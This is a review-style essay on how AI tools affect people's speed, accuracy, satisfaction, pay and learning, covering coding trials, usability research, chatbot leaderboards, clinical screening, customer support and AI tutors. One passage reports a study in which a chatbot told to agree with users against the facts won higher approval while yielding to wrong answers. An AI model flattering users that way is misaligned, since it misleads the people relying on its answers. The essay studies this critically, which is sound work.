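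Dictation improved even though recognition was still imperfect. Practice helped. In the 1999 study, new users needed an average of 7.3 steps to correct an error, while experienced users needed 3.5. Microsoft then redesigned the software for its Tablet PC. It gave dictation and commands separate buttons, so a command could no longer end up in the text, and made it easier to open a list of alternatives for a misheard word. Larson and Mowatt report that users of the new design stopped piling errors on top of errors. Larson and Mowatt also thought dictation had better prospects on devices without a full-size keyboard, where typing is slower. In the break-even rule, the redesign lowered k and x, and the switch to a small device raised H.

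### Better coding models and the programmers who used them

Programmers have to read suggested code much more carefully than a suggested word. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) measured how long they spent checking suggestions from GitHub Copilot, which completes code as they type. On average, they accepted or rejected a suggestion about 6 seconds after it appeared. But they often kept checking after accepting it, and including this time raised the average to 15 seconds. Measuring only how quickly programmers accepted suggestions would have missed more than half of the checking time.

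*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models with better benchmark scores save programmers more time. The 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the others had one of seven models, either as a chatbot or as autocomplete. The models received the task description only if the participant typed it in, so users had to explain what they wanted, as they do in ordinary work.

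People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. People took 78 seconds less with GPT-3.5, 64 less with the larger of two CodeLlama models, and 60 less with GPT-4o, but 10 seconds more with the smaller CodeLlama. Only the GPT-3.5 difference was statistically significant, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

The weakest model helped least, but beyond that, benchmark scores were a poor guide to the size of the benefit. On HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, the chat version of the larger CodeLlama scored 19% higher than the smaller one, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama, but its users were only 8.3% faster. GPT-4o users were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5 users. These comparisons are imprecise, because each model had only about 25 to 35 users. The 95% interval is 3% to 39% for the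 22.8% gain and −11% to 25% for the 8.3% gain. The two gains could therefore be equal, but they seem unlikely to be proportional to the increases in benchmark score.

The programmers' apparent preferences were no better as a guide to how quickly they worked. They accepted 5% of autocomplete suggestions from the larger CodeLlama and 9% from the smaller one, and rated the larger one as less helpful, although its users finished sooner. Many complained that its suggestions ignored the rest of their code. Its chat version also took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. One participant said it was sometimes faster to rely on memory. Others wanted chatbots to give only the code, because long replies took time to read.

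The effect on time also varied by task. AI reduced the time for reorganising data by about 26% and for editing existing code by 17%, but increased it by 11% for algorithm puzzles like those in HumanEval. Mozannar and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it is a reason not to use such puzzles to predict how useful a model will be for other programming.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

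The best-known evidence that AI can slow people down comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

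The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add, each meant to take no more than two hours. They forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with the Claude models of early 2025. The developers earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

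The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, and METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The 19% estimate is adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. Without that adjustment the difference was 34%, because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers' forecasts were a reasonable guide to which tasks would take longer (correlations of about 0.6), but they misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to observe because nobody does the same task both with and without it. METR (2025) considered this mistake a more robust finding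 than the slowdown itself. METR's later data point to a speedup, though selection effects make its size uncertain.

### Why did AI slow them down?

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The first is that the developers were too optimistic about AI. They were free not to use it, so if they had judged it correctly, they would have stopped using it wherever it slowed them down. The second is that they knew their projects extremely well. AI slowed them more on the kinds of tasks they had done before, while one developer who was new to a tool estimated that AI had saved three hours.

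The other three concern the AI. It struggled with such large projects and sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code. It lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that old data would still work. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs, and one wasted at least an hour on a problem before giving up on the AI's solution. Three quarters of the developers read every line it wrote, and more than half said they often had to make major changes.

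These explanations fit the break-even rule. Experts on a familiar project have a low H, an unreliable assistant has a low p, and strict standards raise k. But checking and waiting can't account for everything. In the recordings of AI-allowed tasks that the researchers labelled in detail, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, it takes 119 with it, of which reviewing and waiting make up about 15. The remaining 104 minutes are still more than the whole task takes without AI. Developers did spend a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts and were idle more often. (This is a rough calculation, because it applies percentages from 44 recordings to the whole study.)

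For ten other explanations, the evidence was mixed or missing:

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Being in a study made developers overuse AI | Some said so, but they were not clearly slower than the rest |
| The tasks were unusual | They were normal work, but shorter than average |
| Developers did more than the task required when they had AI | They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast time, which was not significant |
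| Developers chose the order of their tasks | No sign of a bias, but the researchers couldn't rule it out |
| Heavy AI users avoided the study | Nobody gave this reason during recruitment |
| AI made the work slower but easier | Opinions differed; 69% kept using Cursor afterwards |
| First versions written with AI were worse | Changes after review took 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, which was not significant |
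| The developers were unskilled with AI | They did not clearly improve over their first 50 hours with Cursor |
| The AI was slow to respond | Waiting took 4% of the time |
| Developers didn't get the most out of the models | They used little computing power per request; nobody tested other methods |

It is still unclear whether more practice with AI tools would make developers faster. The only developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor was faster with AI, which many readers took as a sign that the others needed practice. But after publication, a second developer turned out to have had over 100 hours of experience, and AI had slowed that person down. The average effect for the two was about zero.

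The researchers found evidence against the last six explanations. AI slowed developers by 24% even when they used similar editors with and without it, so an unfamiliar editor didn't cause the slowdown. Few developers broke the rules: AI appeared in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. Unfinished tasks didn't explain the result either, because the slowdown was 21% among developers who finished everything. Times taken from the recordings gave almost the same slowdown as self-reported ones, and other statistical methods gave similar results. The models were also among the best available at the time.

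Sixteen people are too few to separate so many causes, and Becker and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as speculative. They also warn against applying the result to developers in general, small new projects or later models.

### Why other trials found gains

Other experiments had found that AI makes programmers faster. Becker and colleagues discuss one by Peng and colleagues, in which people with Copilot wrote a simple web server in less than half the time it took people without it. But the task was self-contained, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs.

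*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) presents a more serious challenge. It analyses three randomized trials of Copilot in ordinary company work in 2022 and 2023, at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) per week, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%.

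| | Becker and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16 experts on their own projects | 4,867 company developers, junior and senior |
| Tasks | Chosen before the developer knew whether AI was allowed | Whatever the job required |
| AI | Mostly a chatbot and agent in a code editor | Autocomplete |
| Outcome | Time per task | Pull requests per week |
| Result | 19% more time | 26% more pull requests |

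Differences between the developers studied probably affect the results. At Microsoft, developers who had joined more recently increased their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and longer-serving developers by 8% to 13%. This difference was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with METR's finding that AI slowed developers more on familiar tasks. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found that junior developers generally benefit more, while results for senior developers are mixed. It also found smaller benefits on more complex tasks.

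The quality of the AI can't explain the disagreement, since Copilot in 2022 was much weaker than the models in METR's trial. But its suggestions may have taken less time to check, because a developer can check a line or two of autocomplete much faster than an agent's changes to several files. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025) similarly found that professional developers finished tasks faster with moderate use of either Copilot's autocomplete or its chat, but that heavy use, or using both together, reduced the benefit.

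The two trials also used different measures. METR measured how long each task took, while Cui and colleagues counted pull requests. Becker and colleagues object that AI could lead developers to split the same work into more pull requests, which would raise the count without any gain. Cui and colleagues reply that the size of a pull request tends to stay stable within a company. They found no evidence that code quality fell at Microsoft, where reviewers approved a larger share of the changes, but at Accenture a smaller share of the developers' attempts to compile their code succeeded. METR's measure is better for finding out whether a given task takes less time, because AI couldn't change which tasks the developers had listed. The company trials come closer to measuring how much work gets done in a week, which is what an employer wants to know.

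The 26% estimate applies only to developers who started using Copilot because the company offered it, and many who were offered it never did. In the first months at Microsoft and Accenture, before the control groups got access, offering Copilot raised pull requests by 4.7%, which was not statistically significant. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Including a rough estimate from that trial lowers the overall gain from 26% to 21%.

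## Why satisfaction, preference and performance come apart

The developers in METR's trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. HCI researchers have long known that people's opinion of a tool can differ from how well they do with it. The international standard on usability, ISO 9241-11, therefore separates effectiveness (whether people succeed), efficiency (how much time or effort they need) and satisfaction (how they feel about the tool). Satisfaction is the easiest to measure, because researchers need only ask people to rate a product or choose between two. Public chatbot leaderboards rank models on such choices alone, so it matters how well opinions predict success and speed.

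### How strongly the three measures correlate

Nielsen and Levy (1994), in *Measuring Usability*, collected 57 published studies in which people used competing interfaces. In about three quarters of cases, users preferred the interface they performed better with. Across 113 pairs of interfaces, the correlation between performance and preference was 0.44. Performance therefore accounted for only 19% of the variation in preference (0.44 squared).

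In *Are Effectiveness, Efficiency, and Satisfaction Really Correlated?*, Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) gave 87 people 20 search tasks about programming problems and found almost no relationship between how long people took and how good their solutions were. They recommended treating effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction as independent and measuring all three.

For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) requested the raw results of 386 studies and obtained 73 usable datasets. The correlations were positive but low. *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) analysed 90 usability tests, mostly of business software, and found much higher correlations. In the table, a positive number means that better results on one measure go with better results on the other.

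| | Success and satisfaction | Speed and satisfaction | Success and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornbæk and Law | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Sauro and Lewis, rating after each task | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Sauro and Lewis, rating after the whole test | 0.24 | 0.25 | – |

Much of the disagreement comes from when the researchers asked for ratings. Most studies in the 2007 analysis collected them only once or twice per person, and when Sauro and Lewis looked at ratings from the end of a test, their correlations were nearly as low. Some of the drop between their two rows comes from how they averaged the data. But even when they averaged each person's data over all tasks in both cases, the correlation between success and satisfaction was 0.42 for ratings after each task and 0.24 for ratings at the end. The kind of task probably matters too. Filing an expense report has an obvious end point, so people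 can usually tell whether they have managed it.

Hornbæk and Law found correlations too low for one measure to replace another, but more than 80% of the studies showed a positive relationship between satisfaction and each of the other two measures. The interfaces people preferred were also about 20% faster than the others and had error rates of about 13%, compared with 18%. People therefore tend to prefer the better interface, but a person's rating is weak evidence of how well that person did.

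People are also poor judges of their own performance. Participants estimated their accuracy in six of the datasets and their speed in five. The average correlations with their actual accuracy and speed were 0.22 and 0.30, neither significantly different from zero. With so few studies, the real relationship could be moderate, but researchers can't rely on it.

*Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* examined 19,576 attempts at single tasks. Users failed 29% of them, and they gave 14% of those failures the highest possible ease rating. Sauro defends ratings because 83% of the top ratings came from people who had succeeded, but this is limited evidence, since 71% of all attempts succeeded. The lowest rating is much more informative, because only 22% of the people who gave it had succeeded. Sauro's main explanation is that people don't always realise they have failed, which is also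 a problem for users of a chatbot that gives fluent wrong answers.

### Recommender systems that were accurate and unhelpful

Developers of recommender systems, which suggest films, books or news, relied for years on a benchmark called offline accuracy. They hide part of a record of what people rated or clicked, then score an algorithm on how well it predicts the hidden part. If someone gave a film four stars and the algorithm predicted three and a half, the error is half a star.

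McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) criticised this method in *Being Accurate Is Not Enough*. The hidden items are ones the user has already found, so the test rewards a travel recommender for suggesting places the user has already visited. It also scores items separately, although people see them as a list. Ten books by a favourite author may all be accurate predictions but still make a useless list. The paper cites an experiment in which making book lists more varied lowered their accuracy but made readers more satisfied.

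*Explaining the User Experience of Recommender Systems* (Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) presents a model of how changes to a recommender's algorithm affect users. A change first affects what users perceive, such as the quality and variety of the suggestions. These perceptions, along with personal factors such as how well users know the subject, then affect how satisfied they are and what they do. According to this model, an improvement that nobody notices won't make anyone more satisfied.

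Offline tests can even rank algorithms in the wrong order. Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) compared news recommenders offline and on the live website swissinfo.ch. Recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline and the worst one live, probably because old click records are full of stories that the site had displayed prominently, which live readers don't need help finding. Rossetti, Stella and Zanker (2016) ran both kinds of test with the same participants, so that differences between groups of people couldn't explain a mismatch. The offline ranking again contradicted the one based on users' responses.

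### Explanations that people liked and explanations that helped

Researchers who design explanations for AI advice often test them with a proxy task, an easier substitute for the real one, in which people see an explanation and predict what the AI will decide. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results on this task predict what happens when people make the decision themselves.

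Participants saw photographs of 24 meals. For each meal, a simulated AI judged whether the fat content was above a given percentage, and it was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the real task, 102 others judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with explanations.

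| | Example photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Preferences reversed between the two tasks. People making real decisions preferred the ingredient list, trusted it more and found it more helpful, but it left them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. In the accounting formula for assisted performance, the list raised v, the probability of adopting wrong advice. In the proxy task, people gave higher ratings to the design that was better at exposing errors, but the task's performance score showed no difference between the designs.

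Overall accuracy in the real task did not differ significantly between the designs, because the AI was usually right. The photographs are therefore clearly better only where accepting a wrong recommendation has serious consequences. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that people study the explanation more closely in the proxy task than when they have a decision to make. In a small follow-up, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the photographs, as people had in the proxy task. Thinking aloud may have made them consider each explanation more carefully.

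In a project described on AIhub, a website about AI research, fraud analysts tried three other popular explanation methods, and none improved their decisions. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* criticizes researchers for still testing explanations against a long list of criteria unrelated to any task.

### A smaller model that people liked just as much

Users have even less chance to notice a chatbot's mistakes, because a weak model can write as smoothly as a strong one. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2026), 112 people answered nine questions about a flight manual of over 400 pages. They could read the manual, ask a chatbot that looked up relevant passages before replying, or do both. The chatbot ran on one of three Llama models of different sizes (3, 8 or 70 billion parameters). Participants earned a bonus for correct answers but did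 not learn during the task which ones were correct.

People answered significantly more questions correctly with the 8- or 70-billion-parameter model than with the smallest model, and results for the two larger models did not differ significantly. But on a combined score for usability and satisfaction, the smallest model averaged 7.0, the middle one 4.4 and the largest 7.7. People liked the smallest model about as much as the largest, even though they got more answers wrong with it. They liked the middle model significantly less than the largest, although it helped them about as much.

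Froma and colleagues conclude that model size made little difference to users' opinions. That is fair for most of the individual questions, but it overlooks the middle model's low score. Something other than size may explain that score, since each group had fewer than 40 people and the three models came from different Llama releases. The experiment still clearly shows that accuracy rose from the smallest model to the middle one without any rise in approval.

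### What a vote for a chatbot measures

The best-known preference test is Chatbot Arena, a public website described in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models side by side, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation can't influence the choice. The site combines all the votes into a ranking. Visitors ask their own questions, which makes the test more realistic than an exam, but they vote before anyone knows whether acting on the answer would work.

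User votes carry some information about quality. *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web, and had three experts judge a sample of 100 comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. Some of the disagreement is probably legitimate, because only the user knows what the prompt was for.

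Presentation also affects votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French site of the same kind, to separate the effects of formatting, length and vocabulary. Many of their associations with votes overlapped, so it is hard to attribute votes to any one of them. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared people's ratings with the qualities they had said they wanted. Length, formatting and the wording of refusals were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text-based measures of those qualities. Voters may still be responding to usefulness, since a well-organised answer may be easier to use and a longer one may contain the missing step. Testing this would require following voters until they had used the answer, which none of these studies did.

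Companies can also raise their scores by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites an investigation by Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies had done this privately on Chatbot Arena. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest of the ten scores will then be about 15 points too high on average, so a small lead in the ranking is weak evidence of a better model. Still, the experts partly agree with voters, so the paper goes too far in concluding that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are.

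The closest evidence on success comes from experiments that collected both users' opinions and their results. In RealHumanEval, programmers finished sooner with the larger CodeLlama model but rated it less helpful than the smaller one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a similar mismatch when varying how agreeable a chatbot was. It compared three versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to agree with the user even against the facts, and a standard version with neither instruction.

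All versions scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary exam questions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accurate version was still right 82% of the time, the standard one 60% and the most agreeable one 9%. Yet when 200 people each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the versions, the accurate one received the lowest ratings, averaging 3.7 out of 5 for respect, against 4.5 for the most agreeable one. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails using the chatbot's feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

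Someone choosing a chatbot by approval would thus have rejected the version that best resisted pressure, and their emails would not have been measurably better. But Naveed and Fain point out that they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. Their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its tone rather than its honesty. The emails were also easy to write, which left little room for good feedback to improve them.

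### The case for asking people anyway

People can usually decide whether to use a tool, and their opinions of it help predict whether they will. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) found a correlation of 0.63 between how useful people considered a program and how much they said they used it. For ease of use, the correlation was 0.45. Both measures came from the same people's answers, which tends to inflate correlations, but the relationship is much stronger than most found between satisfaction and success.

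Adoption can matter more than the benefit per user. Suppose one assistant saves its users ten minutes a day but only 30% of employees are willing to use it, while another saves six minutes and 80% use it. The first saves an average of 3 minutes per employee and the second 4.8. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people played a decision-making game with different AI partners. A partner's productivity did not strongly predict whether people liked it, and they generally liked partners less when the gap between the AI's performance and their own was larger. Partners designed to be considerate did not always lower the team's results, so developers may be able to make a tool that people will accept without making it less effective.

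A good experience can also be a benefit in itself. A film recommendation has succeeded if people enjoy it, and a coding assistant that makes work less tiring may be worth having even if it saves no time. In these cases a rating measures the benefit directly. Ratings work less well when the benefit depends on facts that the user can't check. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a headache needs an ambulance can say at once whether the reply was clear and kind, but may not find out until much later whether it was right.

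## From a faster task to a better workplace outcome

People can like an AI tool and finish a task sooner with it while their organisation sees little change. Most jobs consist of many tasks and most results depend on several people, so a gain on one task can lead to a smaller gain in the final result, or none. The gain can also grow if people learn from the tool or reorganise their work around it.

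### The bottleneck formula

Let f be the share of total working time that a tool affects, and s the factor by which it speeds up that share. If the work used to take 1 unit of time, it now takes

new total time = 1 − f + f/s

Suppose an accountant spends 30% of the week writing reports, and a chatbot makes the writing twice as fast. The week's work then takes 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 of the original time, a saving of 15%. Making the writing ten times as fast would save 27%, and even making it instant would save only 30%. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. A chatbot that doubled the speed of 60% of the week's work would also save 30%.

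The formula leaves out any new work the tool creates. If someone now has to spend 5% of the original total time checking the accountant's AI-written reports, the saving falls from 15% to 10%. The formula also adds up the steps as if one person did them in turn. When different people handle different steps, the slowest step limits how many cases are finished per day, so speeding up another step may not increase that number.

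### An accurate eye test in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so Thailand's health ministry wants to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. The country has about 4.5 million diabetes patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses would photograph a patient's eyes and send the images to a specialist elsewhere, and the result could take up to 10 weeks. Google built a model that detected the disease with over 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could, in principle, give a result in under 10 minutes.

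For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the model. Google had designed it to reject images too poor to judge safely, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024) reports that the model rejected 21% of the images, although human readers found them acceptable. If it was right about 90% of the rest, it gave a correct result on the spot for about 71% of all images.

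Patients whose images the model rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses lost time trying to retake or edit the images. The clinics also had to upload every image, and slow internet connections delayed screening. In *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, a nurse describes screening only 10 patients in two hours, although people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

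The model's accuracy was not the problem. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested Google's system on 7,651 patients at nine sites in the national screening programme. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

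The researchers made the system more useful by changing the procedure around it. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began reviewing the rejected images together with the patients' records, and the clinics stopped automatically referring every patient whose image was rejected. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey and a day off work. When the system worked well, nurses could identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner, and one nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own. The fieldwork had no comparison clinics without the model, so we can't tell from it whether patients got treatment sooner on balance.

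### Who does the extra work

In Thailand, some of the burden of faster screening fell on patients who had to travel. Grudin (1988) had described a similar mismatch in office software in *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (CSCW, or computer-supported cooperative work, covers software that groups use together). One example is an automatic meeting scheduler that checks everybody's electronic calendar for a free time. The manager who calls the meeting benefits, but subordinates have to keep calendars they wouldn't otherwise need. If they don't, the scheduler treats all their time as free and books meetings they can't attend. Grudin argues that companies keep building such features because the managers who approve them see the benefit to people like themselves and overlook the extra work for everyone else.

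Voice messages have the same problem. Speaking is faster than typing, but listening is slower than reading, and the listener can't skim. AI-written text could shift work from writers to readers in the same way. Suppose a chatbot saves an employee 20 minutes on a memo but makes it longer, so that each of ten colleagues spends three extra minutes reading it. The readers lose 30 minutes in total, so the company loses 10 minutes overall. A trial that timed only the writer would look like a clear success. Grudin warned that laboratory tests of group software are especially likely to mislead, because experimenters can't easily recreate a workplace's incentives and politics, and because group behaviour unfolds over days or weeks.

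### Customer support, where the task is most of the job

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known workplace study of generative AI, covers a job in which one task takes up most of the day. It followed 5,172 customer support agents who worked for a large business software company. An assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model, monitored each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents therefore didn't have to describe the problem to the AI, which is where many of the health-advice and exam conversations went wrong.

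With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. They finished each chat sooner, handled more chats at once and resolved a slightly larger share of them. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved the most, by about 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. This fits the accounting formula for assisted performance, which predicts smaller gains for experts.

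Some benefits went beyond speed. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often, and fewer of the newer agents quit. Lower turnover may be worth a lot to an employer beyond the 15% gain, because each departure means training a replacement. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total hiring, so they couldn't tell who received the gains.

The company introduced the assistant to different agents at different times, and the researchers compared those who had it with those who didn't yet. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, since the agents who got it first may have differed from the rest. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment with customer service agents on Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce platform. The AI helped agents identify the customer's issue and propose a solution at the start of a chat, but it also affected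 later stages. The effects again varied between workers. The paper suggests that AI may help weaker agents catch up, but advises companies to let top performers use their own judgment and to check whether the tool disrupts their attention. It also recommends measuring both how customers feel about the service and whether their problems get resolved.

### Time saved and pay in Denmark

Most office workers do many different tasks, and a chatbot may help with only a few of them. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied 11 occupations in Denmark in which chatbots should be especially useful, including software development, teaching, journalism and accounting. In late 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

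Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged them to use chatbots and 4% if not, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The researchers therefore compared how each group's pay had changed since then, a method called difference-in-differences. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or who said they saved more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't hire or cut staff differently from other workplaces.

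Chatbots may still have made people more productive, because pay is a poor measure of output. Fortune (2025) reported from an earlier version of the study that workers saved an average of 3% of their time and that only 3–7% of their productivity gains reached them as higher pay. By the bottleneck formula, a chatbot that doubled the speed of 6% of a person's work would save 3% of their time. If a 3% time saving is a 3% gain in productivity, these figures imply a pay rise of 0.1% to 0.2%, too small to detect in a study with a 2% margin of error. The effect on the companies' output is unknown, because the researchers' financial data on firms ended in 2022.

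The time savings are also uncertain because workers estimated their own, and the programmers in METR's trial overestimated theirs. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that Danish workers may have made the same mistake. They doubt that it explains everything, because workers were realistic about their pay, with 97.7% of users saying that chatbots had not affected it.

Recorded hours would not fall if people filled the saved time with other work, and 85% of users said they spent it on other tasks. Fewer than 10% took more breaks. Chatbots had also led to new kinds of tasks for 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote them, and for about 17% of users whose employers were more active. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing the AI's output or making sure its use met ethical and legal rules. Some of the extra work went to people who had never used a chatbot, as Grudin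 would have predicted. One in ten teachers who didn't use chatbots reported new work because of them, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

Chatbot users did differ from non-users on one official measure. They were more likely to have changed occupation since November 2022. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but too few users switched to raise the average. Chatbots may have helped people enter better-paid work by giving them expertise they lacked. But people who have just changed jobs may also have more reason to use a chatbot, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

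### Doing well with AI and learning from it

Measuring uplift while people are using AI doesn't show what they can do afterwards, so researchers have to test them again without it. An employee who always has an AI assistant may not need to manage without it, but a student in an exam does, as does anyone who has to notice the AI's mistakes.

Outages at the customer support company provided such a test by accident. When the assistant stopped working, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they got it. Ordinary practice could explain some of the improvement, but it was largest among agents who had used the assistant longer and followed its suggestions more closely, which suggests they had learned from it.

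*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested learning directly. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, and a random subset could use ordinary AI tools. Everyone then took a test without AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and the advantage persisted a week later. Access to AI barely changed the quality of the first essay, but students who had been given access wrote better essays unaided a week later. A trial that assessed only the first essay would have missed most of the benefit.

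Students who mainly asked the AI for explanations improved more in the later essay. Those who had the AI write text for them produced better essays at first, but lost this advantage once they had to write alone. The students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have improved more because they were more interested in learning.

A much longer trial at the University of Maryland found the opposite overall effect. The university had developed an AI tutor based on GPT-4o and wanted to test it before offering it to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students in the classes of 30 instructors and reported the results in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, released in October 2026. They randomly chose half of the instructors to add the tutor to their course websites for the autumn 2025 semester. The tutor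 answered questions using material the instructor had selected.

Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, this would move a student from the middle of the class to below about 64% of it. Across all courses the drop was 0.29, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Access also lowered participation in activities on the course website, such as discussions, assignments and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations. Of the students' requests to the tutor, 73.8% asked for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% concerned practice or exam preparation, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on their own work.

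The grade result is less certain than the number of students suggests, because the researchers randomized instructors. A few unusually strict or generous graders could have affected it, although comparing sections of the same course reduces this risk. Instructors also knew whether their class had the tutor. Students in the other classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots. If so, the trial measured the effect of adding an official tutor to a course, rather than the effect of AI compared with none.

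The two experiments' results may still be compatible. In the shorter one, students with AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. In the Maryland experiment, the tutor seems to have replaced some of the work that instructors had designed to help students learn. Asking for explanations may therefore help or harm students, depending on what they would otherwise have done with the time.

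Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied Goblins, an AI maths tutor that schools in Arizona offered to 6,000 pupils. Teachers chose the problems, and the AI helped pupils through them step by step. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. The study wasn't randomized, and keener pupils may have both practised more and scored higher, so its evidence of a gain is much weaker than the Maryland trial's evidence of a loss.

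Students may also differ in how well they can use AI. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people studied a technical subject on their own, with either a language model or traditional materials. The model raised average performance. Grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who improved, but skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them did. Giving participants diagrams of how the subject's main concepts fit together made the results less unequal.

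Researchers have few studies of this kind to compare. In November 2026, Stanford University's AI Hub for Education counted 52 papers that could establish the effects of generative AI in schools, up from 20 in March, but still called the evidence sparse.

### Why a short study can miss a benefit
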